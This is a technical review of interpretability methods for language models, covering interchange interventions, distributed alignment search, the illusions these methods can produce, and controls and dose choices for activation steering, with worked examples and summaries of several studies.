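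Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. The 16 inputs form 256 pairs, and swapping both $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives the predicted answer on all of them. Swapping only $h_1$ gives the predicted answer on 168 pairs, or 66 percent, which is modest because an intervention that changes nothing would match on 50 percent. Language models have far too many possible pairs to test them all, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes.

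### Learning which subspace to swap

A language model rarely keeps a concept in a few units of its own. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for a subspace that may involve every coordinate of the activation. If the columns of a matrix $P$ are $k$ directions of length one at right angles to each other, swapping their subspace gives

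$$\tilde{h} = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ is the base activation and $h_s$ the source activation. DAS learns $P$ as follows:

1. Choose a hypothesis, a layer, a token position and the number of directions $k$.
2. Draw a base and a source input, and use the hypothesis to work out which output should follow the swap.
3. Run the model with the swap and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the predicted output a low probability.
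4. Adjust $P$ to lower the loss, leaving the model's own weights alone.
5. After many repetitions, measure IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

On the paper's two test tasks, DAS did at least as well as a brute-force search over groups of units, and it found one alignment with an IIA of 100 percent. Researchers have to find a suitable size $k$ by trial and error, though a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns the size.

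Researchers with a weak probe can swap internal states along the probe's direction or use DAS to search for a better subspace at the same layer. If DAS succeeds where the probe's direction fails, the layer may well contain something the model uses, but the result is not evidence that the model uses the probe's direction.

### A date probe and a damaging subspace

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) compared a probe with what they describe as a DAS subspace. They asked models questions such as how many days there are between March 15 and June 22. At layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, a probe predicted a date's position in the year with an R² of 0.98. Ablating the probe's directions lowered accuracy on the questions by only 0.6 percentage points, while ablating a four-dimensional DAS subspace at the same layer lowered it from 42 percent to 0.

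The average angle between the two subspaces, which Fadnavis and colleagues call the readout-mediator angle, was 88 degrees. Random subspaces would be about as far apart, because almost any two directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles. A typical cosine between random directions is $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02, which corresponds to 88.8 degrees. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe reads the date from a part of the activation that the model does not compute with.

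However, they trained their subspace by removing it rather than by swapping, so their procedure has no source inputs. It removes the subspace from the activations, checks how probable the right answer still is, and adjusts the subspace accordingly. The published algorithm minimizes the loss on the right answer, which would find directions the model can easily do without. But the final loss they report for this subspace is about −105, and a loss of this kind can't be negative, so they presumably maximized the loss instead. Elsewhere they call the procedure "ablation-maximising".

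The comparison is unfair because the researchers chose the probe's directions for predicting dates, but chose the other subspace for doing as much damage as possible when removed. Removing that subspace would probably have done more harm even if the model did use the probe's directions. The random subspaces are a weak control because the researchers didn't optimize them to do damage.

Two details suggest that the ablation did more than remove the dates. Afterward, none of the model's answers began with a number, although a model missing only the dates should still have given numbers, just wrong ones. The subspace also accounted for 19 percent of the activation's length, compared with 3 percent for the probe's directions and 4 percent for random ones. But the model still solved all 160 arithmetic and counting problems, so the ablation did not disrupt its output in general.

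The angle adds little to this evidence. The four directions in which the activations vary most were also at about 87 degrees to the trained subspace, and ablating them lowered performance by 18.5 points. A subspace can therefore be nearly at right angles to the trained one and still have a large effect on performance. Fadnavis and colleagues acknowledge that a right angle alone does not show that a subspace has no effect.

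The result for the probe is more convincing because four-dimensional versions of INLP and LEACE did no harm either. The model's answers therefore probably don't depend on those directions at that layer, though the model may still get the date another way, perhaps from the words of the question. The probe's high R² is not strong evidence of computation, since a probe on an untrained copy of another model, Pythia-1.4B, reached 0.956.

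A fair test would use swaps for both the probe's subspace and one learned by DAS. The base question could ask for the number of days from March 15 to June 22, which is 99, and the source question could change the start date to April 14. If a subspace holds the start date, swapping it should make the model answer 69. Researchers could then compare the IIA of the two subspaces, using other pairs of this kind to train DAS.

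### The dormant-pathway illusion

Even DAS trained on swaps can find a subspace that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The unit $h_3$ carries the signal. The unit $h_1$ also varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

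With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Swapping along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one, adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the base activation, giving $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for the source input. The direction would pass the test on every pair of inputs because the swap uses the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, yet neither unit carries the signal to the output in ordinary runs.

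Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model predicts the right name, "Mary", partly by tracking whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. The researchers trained two DAS directions to carry this position, one in the hidden units of an MLP layer and the other in the residual stream at the same depth. They then measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 percent means the model has no preference on average, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong name.

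| What they swapped | Reduction in preference (percent) | Answers changed to the wrong name (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP layer's hidden units | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

MLP layers are prone to this illusion because they have many disconnected directions. This layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything downstream. To test for the illusion, Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the learned direction and repeated the swap. That part has no effect of its own, so removing it should only slightly weaken a genuine direction's effect. Most of this direction's effect disappeared. They consider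 the direction in the residual stream genuine, partly because it fits earlier findings about the model's attention heads.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. The toy network bears them out. Its supposedly genuine direction, $h_3$, also splits into a disconnected part and a dormant one:

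$$(0, 0, 1) = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

Moving along $(\tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$ changes the output by $-\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$, so this part is disconnected. The amount of $(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$ in the activation is $-\tfrac{x}{3} + \tfrac{x}{3} = 0$ for every input, so this part is dormant. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the illusory direction and the genuine one.

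Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. But this does not easily account for the table's two rows for the MLP layer. Swapping every hidden unit of the layer transfers all the position information it has, and this did not weaken the model's preference at all, so the model was not relying on that layer to pass on the position in these sentences. The learned direction may still help to change the model's behavior, but it is misleading about how the model normally works.

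### Learned effects that exceed the whole state

In the residual stream, too, the learned direction had a larger effect (140.7 percent) than swapping the entire state (123.6 percent), even though the entire state includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this happens and how common it is in *Whose Effect Is It?*

Suppose the base and source activations differ by $(1, 0)$ and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the whole state raises the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction $(0.92, 0.38)$ moves the activation by $(0.85, 0.35)$ and raises the output by 1.21. The partial swap has a larger effect because it leaves out the rest of the difference, $(0.15, -0.35)$, which would lower the output by 0.21. It also changes the second coordinate, even though the base and source have the same value there.

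Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this holds generally, as long as the changes are small enough for the output to respond roughly linearly. If researchers divide the difference between two activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole. Swapping one part can have a larger effect than swapping the whole only when the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. If the output in the example depended only on the second coordinate, the dormant-pathway illusion would appear again, because swapping along $(0.71, 0.71)$ would raise the output by 0.5 even though swapping the whole state would not change it.

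DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss tends to find directions that have a larger effect when swapped than the whole state does, because the loss keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even beyond its probability in the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions on 90 tasks in 14 models. At the last state before the output, swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. In 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could exceed that effect, the DAS direction did. The median effect of the DAS direction was 1.6 to 3 times that of the whole state, depending on the model.

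They then changed only the loss, so that it penalized any difference from the effect of changing the input. With the same initial directions, the effect after training differed from that target by a median of 3 percent. Most of the excess had therefore come from the original training objective.

Six smaller models showed a similar pattern earlier in the network. Swapping the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, swapping the DAS direction had an effect but swapping the whole state had no significant effect. Most of these DAS effects were small.

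In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completed "This movie is" after a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished". At layer 10, swapping the whole state at "cherished" had about a tenth of the effect of changing the entire review, while swapping only the DAS direction had 86 percent of that effect. Freezing the attention patterns from the base run reduced the DAS direction's effect to 9 percent, so the direction had worked mainly by making the model attend more to that word. At "sweet" in layer 8, swapping the DAS direction and swapping the whole state had almost equal effects, at 53 and 54 percent.

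Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check for any learned direction:

1. Swap the whole state at the same location and measure the effect, with a confidence interval. Do this for the location alone and together with one other part of the text, in case the model needs both, and use the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect. Do not treat the excess over 1 as stronger evidence about the location.
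3. If the whole state has no clear effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the model uses the location.

They also advise repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The check takes at most five runs of the model per pair and no training. It is worth running because it would have caught the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP layer straight away. Researchers should also apply it to the size of the change in the output, as well as to IIA. IIA only counts matching answers, so when swapping the whole state already gives the predicted answer on every pair, IIA can't show that a direction has three times the effect.

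The check compares only the sizes of effects, so passing it does not show that a direction carries the intended concept. A direction that fails is not necessarily spurious: swapping the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, but Makelov and colleagues had separate evidence for that direction. The theory and measurements also concern swaps, and Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that their numbers do not carry over to ablation or steering.

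These results are partly reassuring for researchers using a probe, because inflated effects come mainly from choosing a direction for its effect on the output. Inside the network, swapping along the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of swapping the whole state, summed over all locations in all but one task. Tanyel and Ayvaz also reanalyzed the published scores of CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks. On the ten tasks unaffected by a fault in the benchmark's code, DAS scored higher than the whole state in all 90 results, while methods that choose a direction without using the output did so in 76 of 600. If a swap along a probe's direction or a difference of means changes the output, the change can't be the result of training the direction to have a large effect.

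### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS swaps a linear subspace, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. One could instead use a nonlinear alignment map to transform the activation into new variables, swap some of them, and transform the result back. This approach might seem useful when a linear probe is weak because the model represents the concept nonlinearly.

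Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on such maps, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that gives the same answers, so passing the test is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation exists for every possible output. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activation, carry out the algorithm's steps itself, and return an activation that the network only has to turn into the predicted answer.

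Their experiments show that this can happen. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 percent on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so a simple map that works may still be informative. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, a problem they call the nonlinear representation dilemma. It closely resembles the dispute about whether to penalize powerful probes.

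Geiger and colleagues suggest tying such questions to generalization and prediction. A map that has learned the algorithm itself may fail on new kinds of input, while one that reflects how the network works should predict the results of untried swaps. This advice is sensible but doesn't remove every problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS directions on held-out prompts from one set of tasks about cities and other entities, and swapping along those directions still had a larger effect than swapping the whole state in 223 of 224 cases.

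The proof is less of a problem for a weak probe's direction. A swap along one fixed direction only copies a single number from one run to another, so it can't carry out an algorithm for the model. If the swap changes the answer as predicted, the model's later layers must have done the rest of the computation.

### A "truth" subspace that held the model's verdict

A swap can work exactly as predicted and still involve a different concept from the one researchers had in mind. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied DAS to three chat models that were checking arithmetic. It found a subspace that seemed to represent arithmetic truth, and intervening on it could correct the models' wrong verdicts.

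The researchers then trained probes on the subspace. On held-out samples, a probe for whether the arithmetic was correct did no better than chance, while a probe for the model's verdict was always right. So the subspace held the answer the model was about to give. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they became more accurate by bypassing this subspace.

Both probe results can hold only if the models' verdicts on those samples didn't track the truth, because otherwise a probe could have inferred the truth from the verdict and beaten chance. The samples therefore separated truth from verdict much better than most datasets do. Suppose a model judges 90 percent of statements correctly, and a subspace holds only its verdict. If researchers swap this subspace and predict the results from the truth of the source statement, they will be right for about 90 percent of pairs and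 might well report an IIA of 90 percent for truth.

The two hypotheses predict different answers only when the model misjudges the source statement. If the model wrongly accepts a false sum and researchers copy its state into another run, the model should answer "false" if they copied a truth subspace and "true" if they copied a verdict subspace. Only about 20 of 200 randomly chosen pairs would have a misjudged source statement, so it is better to look for these pairs deliberately and report their results separately.

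Moving to an earlier layer could also help, since the model may not have computed its answer yet. But the same question applies to any concept that correlates with the answer, including the model's confidence and how plausible a statement sounds.

### What a successful swap adds to a weak probe

For a weak probe, the best first test is to swap the whole state at the layer and position where the probe found its signal, which requires no training and no choice of direction. If the output doesn't change, the model probably isn't passing the concept through that location for this behavior, and a better direction there is unlikely to help. The model may still use a copy of the concept at another position or layer. If the output does change, something in the state affects it, and researchers can then swap only the component along the difference of means or the probe's direction to see how much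 of the effect it accounts for.

A successful swap is stronger evidence of a causal role than a high probe score, because it shows that the output depends on the activation's position along the probe's direction, at values the model actually produces. If the swaps use new examples, success also makes it unlikely that the probe only fitted noise, since a direction fitted to noise would rarely move the output consistently toward the source's answer. A successful swap doesn't show that steering will work, because steering often pushes activations well beyond their usual range.

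A failed swap is much less informative, because a swap's effect shrinks quickly when the direction is imprecise. If the inputs differ along a true direction, and the estimated direction has a cosine of $c$ with it, the swap transfers only $c^2$ of the difference. A cosine of 0.71 transfers half, and a cosine of 0.32 transfers a tenth. Directions estimated from 60 examples per class can easily be this poor. Steering can partly compensate for a poor direction with a larger multiple, but a swap has no adjustable strength. Researchers should compare the effect of a failed swap with the effect expected from $c^2$ before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

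A swap test should also run in both directions, using each input once as the base and once as the source. In the film review example, one trained direction for "cherished" had a large effect when the source review was negative, but when the source was positive it had only 3 percent of the effect of changing the whole review. A direction like this pushes the model toward one answer but doesn't carry the sentiment of the source. Random directions are too easy a comparison, because in thousands of dimensions a swap along one of them transfers almost nothing. A direction fitted to shuffled labels is a stricter control, because it is more likely to align with directions in which the activations vary.

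The main difficulty with swapping is constructing the paired inputs. A probe can be trained on labeled examples that differ in any number of ways, but a swap requires a base and a source that differ in the concept and in little else, with corresponding tokens in corresponding positions. Swapping the whole state also transfers any other difference between them, such as length. Each swap also requires a prediction of what the model should output afterward.

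Researchers sometimes have to build new pairs to rule this out. In CausalGym's subject-verb agreement tasks, the base and source sentences have different nouns, such as "minister" and "senators", so they differ in more than number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built some pairs that differed only in number and others that differed only in the noun. Changing only the noun had no effect on average, and the excess of DAS was about the same in the number-only pairs as in the originals. Number-only pairs are easy to build because adding an "s" to a noun changes little else.

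The precision of IIA also depends on the number of independent pairs. With 100 independent pairs, an IIA near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Sixty positive and 60 negative examples can form 3,600 pairs if every combination is usable, but those pairs contain no more independent information than the 120 examples. A swap along an existing direction can use all the available pairs for testing if the examples weren't used to fit the direction. DAS also needs a separate training set, and even a single direction in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers to fit. When labeled examples are so scarce that the probe is weak, DAS is usually harder to justify than a swap along an existing direction.

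## Adding the direction and measuring the change in behavior

Steering needs no matched pairs of inputs, so researchers can add a multiple of the direction, called the dose, while the model responds to ordinary prompts, and compare the responses with unsteered ones. But a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so a steering test needs comparisons:

1. Set some prompts aside for a final test, and use the rest to choose the settings.
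2. Steer at several doses, both toward the concept and away from it.
3. Repeat this with several random directions of the same length, with a more structured direction at right angles to the tested one, and with the tested direction at a layer where it shouldn't work.
4. Score the target behavior, the fluency of the text and the model's other abilities separately.
5. Fix the direction, layer and dose, then run the final test once.

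### Setting the dose

The typical length of an activation differs between models and between layers. A push of length 10 is 20 percent of an activation of length 50 but only 5 percent of one of length 200. Researchers can make doses comparable by setting them as a fraction $c$ of the activation's length:

$$\tilde{h} = h + c\,\|h\|\,u$$

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows how doses can mislead when they aren't scaled to the activation's length. Wu, Zhao and Chen steered five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) toward concepts such as Paris. When they added the raw difference of means with a fixed multiplier, the effect grew steadily with model size, as if larger models were easier to steer. But the resulting push varied across models from 12 to 27 percent of the activation's length, with no consistent relation to model size.

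With scaled doses, and with the layer and dose chosen on separate concepts, the trend was no longer significant. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate trend is still possible. The units were only part of the problem. Changing only how the effect was measured, or only how the layer and dose were chosen, also made the trend disappear.

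A push that is small relative to an activation's length can still move it far outside its usual range along the tested direction. Suppose activations have a length of 100 and a standard deviation of 2 along that direction. A dose of $c = 0.1$ is then a push of 10, or five standard deviations. Researchers should report the dose both as a fraction of activation length, so that it can be compared across models, and in standard deviations, to show how unusual the resulting activation is.

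### Steering in both directions

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next while a model was writing a story. They then steered two models along the direction of a probe for social events (events that change the relations between characters), at doses from 1 to 32 standard deviations.

In a pilot with Gemma-4-31B, steering away from social events at 8 standard deviations lowered their share by 13.9 percentage points. Steering toward social events also lowered their share, by 11.7 points, so the first drop alone is not evidence of successful control. The language model that labeled the events marked the narrative as broken down in 29 of 30 stories steered away from social events and 22 of 30 steered toward them. At higher doses, every steered story broke down and contained no events. The researchers scored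 these stories as zero, so both directions appeared to reduce social events by exactly the same amount.

Steering shifted OLMo-3.1-32B's behavior in the intended direction. At 16 standard deviations, steering toward social events raised their share by 17.1 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24.4. At 32 standard deviations, the increase was 26.1 points and the decrease was 32.7.

Testing several doses is more informative than testing one, because general damage to the model is unlikely to steadily increase a behavior on one side of zero and steadily decrease it on the other. Liu and Sreedhar (2026), in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions that invite errors such as ignoring base rates. The share of biased answers fell steadily from 69 percent at a dose of −5 to 31 percent at +5, and none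 of the answers were incoherent. Wu, Zhao and Chen, however, found that the effect rose, peaked at low to intermediate doses and then declined as the output deteriorated.

Testing many doses adds few independent observations, because neighboring doses usually give similar results. *CogBias* (2026), another study of steering against cognitive biases, reports a rank correlation of −0.87 between dose and bias across 744 observations. These come from 31 doses in each of 24 combinations of dataset, model and layer, so the evidence is closer to 24 dose curves than to 744 separate experiments.

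### Choosing directions for comparison

In the OLMo experiment, steering along a random direction at right angles to the probe's direction also lowered the share of social events, by 6.6 points at 16 standard deviations and 7.8 at 32. Some of the effect of steering away from social events may therefore come from disturbing the model in general. Compared with the random direction instead of the unsteered model, steering toward social events at 16 standard deviations raises their share by 23.7 points rather than 17.1, and steering away lowers it by 17.8 points rather than 24.4. The probe's direction can still raise or lower the share, but steering toward social events now has the larger effect.

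Jung and colleagues used only one random direction, so we can't tell whether a shift of 7 or 8 points is typical. More directions also make the comparison more convincing. If the tested direction were no different from $K$ random ones, it would have the largest effect with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is 50 percent with one random direction, 17 percent with five, and 5 percent with 19.

Having a larger effect than random directions, even many of them, may not show that a direction's effect is specific, because the model may respond much more strongly to directions that carry some real information. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a particular task. In Qwen, the function vector for the target task had a normalized effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction. But three structured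 comparison directions of the same length had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. With only the random direction for comparison, the vector would have seemed specific to its task. In Llama, the function vector did appear specific, with an effect of 0.824 compared with at most 0.085 for four other directions.

Researchers can make a comparison direction orthogonal to the tested one by subtracting the overlap and rescaling what remains to the original length. This matters most for a structured comparison direction, such as one for a related concept, because it may overlap considerably with the tested direction. A random direction is already nearly orthogonal to the tested one.

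Directions fitted to shuffled labels need the same treatment. Suppose researchers average the differences between positive and negative activations over many pairs, and each difference is the sum of a shared part and an equally long part specific to that pair. In the real average, the shared part keeps its full length and the specific parts largely cancel out. For a control, the researchers randomly flip the sign of each difference before averaging. The shared part then largely cancels out too, so the two parts of the control's average are about the same size. The control's cosine with the real direction is therefore typically more than 0.5 in absolute value, however many pairs there are. When rescaled to the real direction's length, the control can deliver over half of the real push, either toward the concept or away from it. *SteerCheck* (2026) measures how much of the target direction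 such controls retain.

Pushes of equal length may also disrupt the model to different degrees. Researchers can match directions by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did when comparing probe weights with the difference of means. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found that the difference of means had a much larger effect than random directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels or directions matched for disruption.

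### Effects that fade between layers

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read stories and rate how happy or sad they were. Linear probes on the activations predicted these ratings well, but steering along a probe's weights at one layer didn't change them. It shifted the outputs of probes at later layers, but the shift disappeared within a few layers. Steering at seven layers at once did change the ratings, and so did steering at one layer along the difference of means.

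Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers corrected the single push. But later layers mostly add to the residual stream, so the pushed vector may still have been present but gone undetected because probes at those layers read along different directions. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the component along the original direction shrinks. Steering at seven layers also adds up to a larger total push, so researchers should compare it with a single push of the same total size.

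If the researchers had tested only the probe's weights at one layer, they might have concluded that the model doesn't use what the probe reads. The choice of layer can also distort comparisons between models. The share of concepts that passed the tests of Wu, Zhao and Chen ranged from 25 to 88 percent across the Qwen3 models when the layer was fixed two-thirds of the way through each model. When the layer and dose were chosen using other concepts, the share ranged from 71 to 100 percent, and every model worked best at a depth of about 80 percent.

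Steering at a layer where the direction should have no effect is a useful control. If steering works equally well there, its effect probably doesn't depend on the representation the probe found.

### Side effects

A steered model may show more of the target behavior because it has lost something else. In OLMo, steering toward social events at the highest dose lowered the share of events involving a change within a character by 16.1 percentage points and the share involving the physical world by 24.5. An event could have several labels, so a rise in one did not require the others to fall. Seven of the 100 stories contained no events. Steering toward one concept also often affects related ones. For example, Bigelow and colleagues found that steering toward sadness raised the model's ratings of anger.

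Raj proposes a way to choose a dose with such costs in mind. The study covers seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

1. Choose the layer by its effect on the behavior alone.
2. At that layer, measure how each dose changes accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.
3. Discard any dose for which the lower confidence bound on the change falls below a set limit, such as a loss of 1 percentage point.
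4. Choose the remaining dose with the largest effect on the behavior.
5. Freeze these settings and test them on new prompts and new benchmark questions.

The effects on behavior ranked similarly on the original and new prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The limits on lost accuracy were less reliable. Only 37.5 percent of the settings chosen with the 1-point limit passed the final test for both behavior and accuracy, compared with 72.7 percent for the 3-point limit and 76.8 percent for the 5-point limit.

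The low figure for the 1-point limit doesn't necessarily mean that steering usually lowers accuracy by more than a point. Suppose steering changes 6 percent of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, correcting as many as it spoils. The true loss is zero, but the lower bound on the change in accuracy is still below −1 point. A benchmark of this size is rarely large enough to confirm that a loss is under 1 point unless steering leaves nearly all the answers unchanged.

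Some of the frozen settings passed the three benchmarks but still reduced performance on capabilities that Raj hadn't used to choose the dose.

An intervention's usable effect can be much smaller than its largest effect. In *CogBias*, the best doses reduced bias in Llama by 26 to 30 percent, but a low dose that lowered capability by less than 1 percentage point reduced bias by only 5 to 9 percent.

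### Activations outside the natural range

The doses that worked in OLMo were 16 and 32 times the standard deviation the researchers measured at the end of each story's first event. Activations may vary more across all tokens, but many of the resulting activations are probably ones the model never produces by itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how such activations can produce the right behavior by the wrong route. Their example is a small network with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero:

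$$s = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Each class has two kinds of input. For class A, the activations are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, which score 0.25 and 0.5. For class B, they are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, which both score 0. The third unit's output is 0 for all four.

The difference of means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, which scores 0.5, so the network now outputs class A. But the whole score comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates, so steering succeeds without using either of the network's normal routes to class A.

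In the earlier two-coordinate example, adding the difference of means turned a negative activation into one that a positive input could have produced, because the noise was the same in both classes. Here the two kinds of input in class B don't match those in class A, so adding the difference of means can create an activation that no real input would produce.

Unnatural activations can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same push leads to class A in some contexts but to an unrelated class C in others, even though the unsteered network would never choose C there. Testing only the first kind of context would miss the change to class C. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural distribution and testing it in varied contexts. They also point out that some departures are harmless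 because they don't affect later layers.

Steering at the lowest strength that works reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In the example, the length of the added vector equals the distance between the two class averages, which most researchers would consider modest.

### Variation between prompts

An average effect can hide many prompts on which steering backfires. If 55 prompts move 10 points toward the target and 45 move 10 points away, the average gain is 1 point, which looks like a weak but consistent effect.

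*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) found that, in many of its datasets, steering shifted the model's behavior in the opposite direction to the one intended on almost half of the inputs. This happened partly because the steering directions also affected the model's preference for answering "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", even though these answers were balanced in the training data.

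A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), notes that in Tan and colleagues' experiments, behaviors that were hard to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen. The dataset therefore seems to matter more than the model. Steering had weaker effects when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. A steering test should report the average change in behavior and the share of prompts for which the behavior changes in the wrong direction.

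### Reporting a null result

When steering changes none of $n$ independent cases, the largest true rate compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. The model then ignored the error, corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. Probes on Gemma-2-9B predicted which of these would happen better than always guessing the most common outcome. The researchers then steered the model along the direction of a probe for following the error. In 726 cases where the model had ignored the error, steering never switched it to a wrong answer, which gives an upper bound of 0.41 percent on the rate of switching.

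This bound is too tight, because the 726 cases are 66 examples at 11 doses, one of which was zero. An example that doesn't change at a dose of 8 probably won't change at 10 either. Counting only the 66 examples as independent gives a bound of about 4.4 percent. That still rules out a large effect on these examples, but not an occasional one.

The bound also applies only to the steering strengths tested. Jia and Mu added up to 10 units along a direction of length one, without scaling this to the length of the activations. If a typical activation had a length of 200, their largest addition would have been 5 percent of it. The result does not extend to other directions at the same layer either. When they steered with a set of eight directions from a probe, the outcome changed in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the error (24.6 percent, with an interval from 15 to 37 percent).

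Steering with a single direction made no clear difference to the error rate within any of the three kinds of case. Their first summary of these results wrongly suggested an effect because it pooled all three kinds, and the pooled error rate seemed to rise from 5.3 to as much as 30.3 percent. The pooled rate depended on the mix of cases, since the rate was about 0 percent when the model ignored or corrected the error and 94 percent when it followed the error.

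Liu and Sreedhar report a more carefully limited null result. They repeated their bias experiment on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a reasoning model. Linear probes could still distinguish the biased cases, but the share of biased answers varied by only 5.0 percentage points across the full range of doses, with no consistent trend. In the original Llama, the share had changed steadily by 37.5 points. They tried four layers, including the one where the probe was most accurate.

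They conclude only that a fixed push of the same raw size did not give comparable control, and they leave open whether scaled doses, changing doses or pushes at several layers would work. In an additional test, they steered only around the final answer, which also had no effect. But that push barely changed the model's predictions, so the result is uninformative. Researchers should check that a push measurably changed the model's predictions before interpreting a null result, just as they would refit a probe after an ablation.

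### What successful steering supports

If steering passes these tests, adding the direction at that layer and strength is enough to change the behavior on prompts like those tested. The model still may not use the direction when it isn't being steered, and the direction may not represent the concept it is labeled with.

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on where one object was relative to another. A probe could read whether the answer was "above" or "below" with 94 percent accuracy, but the model itself chose correctly only 59 percent of the time. Amplifying the vertical direction in layers 20 to 24 raised the model's accuracy to 79 percent and left its accuracy on left-right questions almost unchanged. The same intervention in layers 2 to 6 had no effect.

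Steering raised accuracy by 21 points with the real images and by 19 when the researchers replaced every image with a gray blank, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the image. The results above therefore don't show that steering helped the model give a right answer it had already extracted from the image. Tests with black images, noise, scrambled images and mismatched photographs confirmed that the model's unsteered answers to vertical questions hardly depended on the image either.

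Liao and colleagues attribute the result to the model's tendency to answer "above". That can't fully explain it, because a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent when both answers count equally, and this one scored 70 percent with a blank image. The model must have inferred some answers from the questions alone, perhaps because lamps are usually above tables. The direction doesn't represent where the objects are in the picture.

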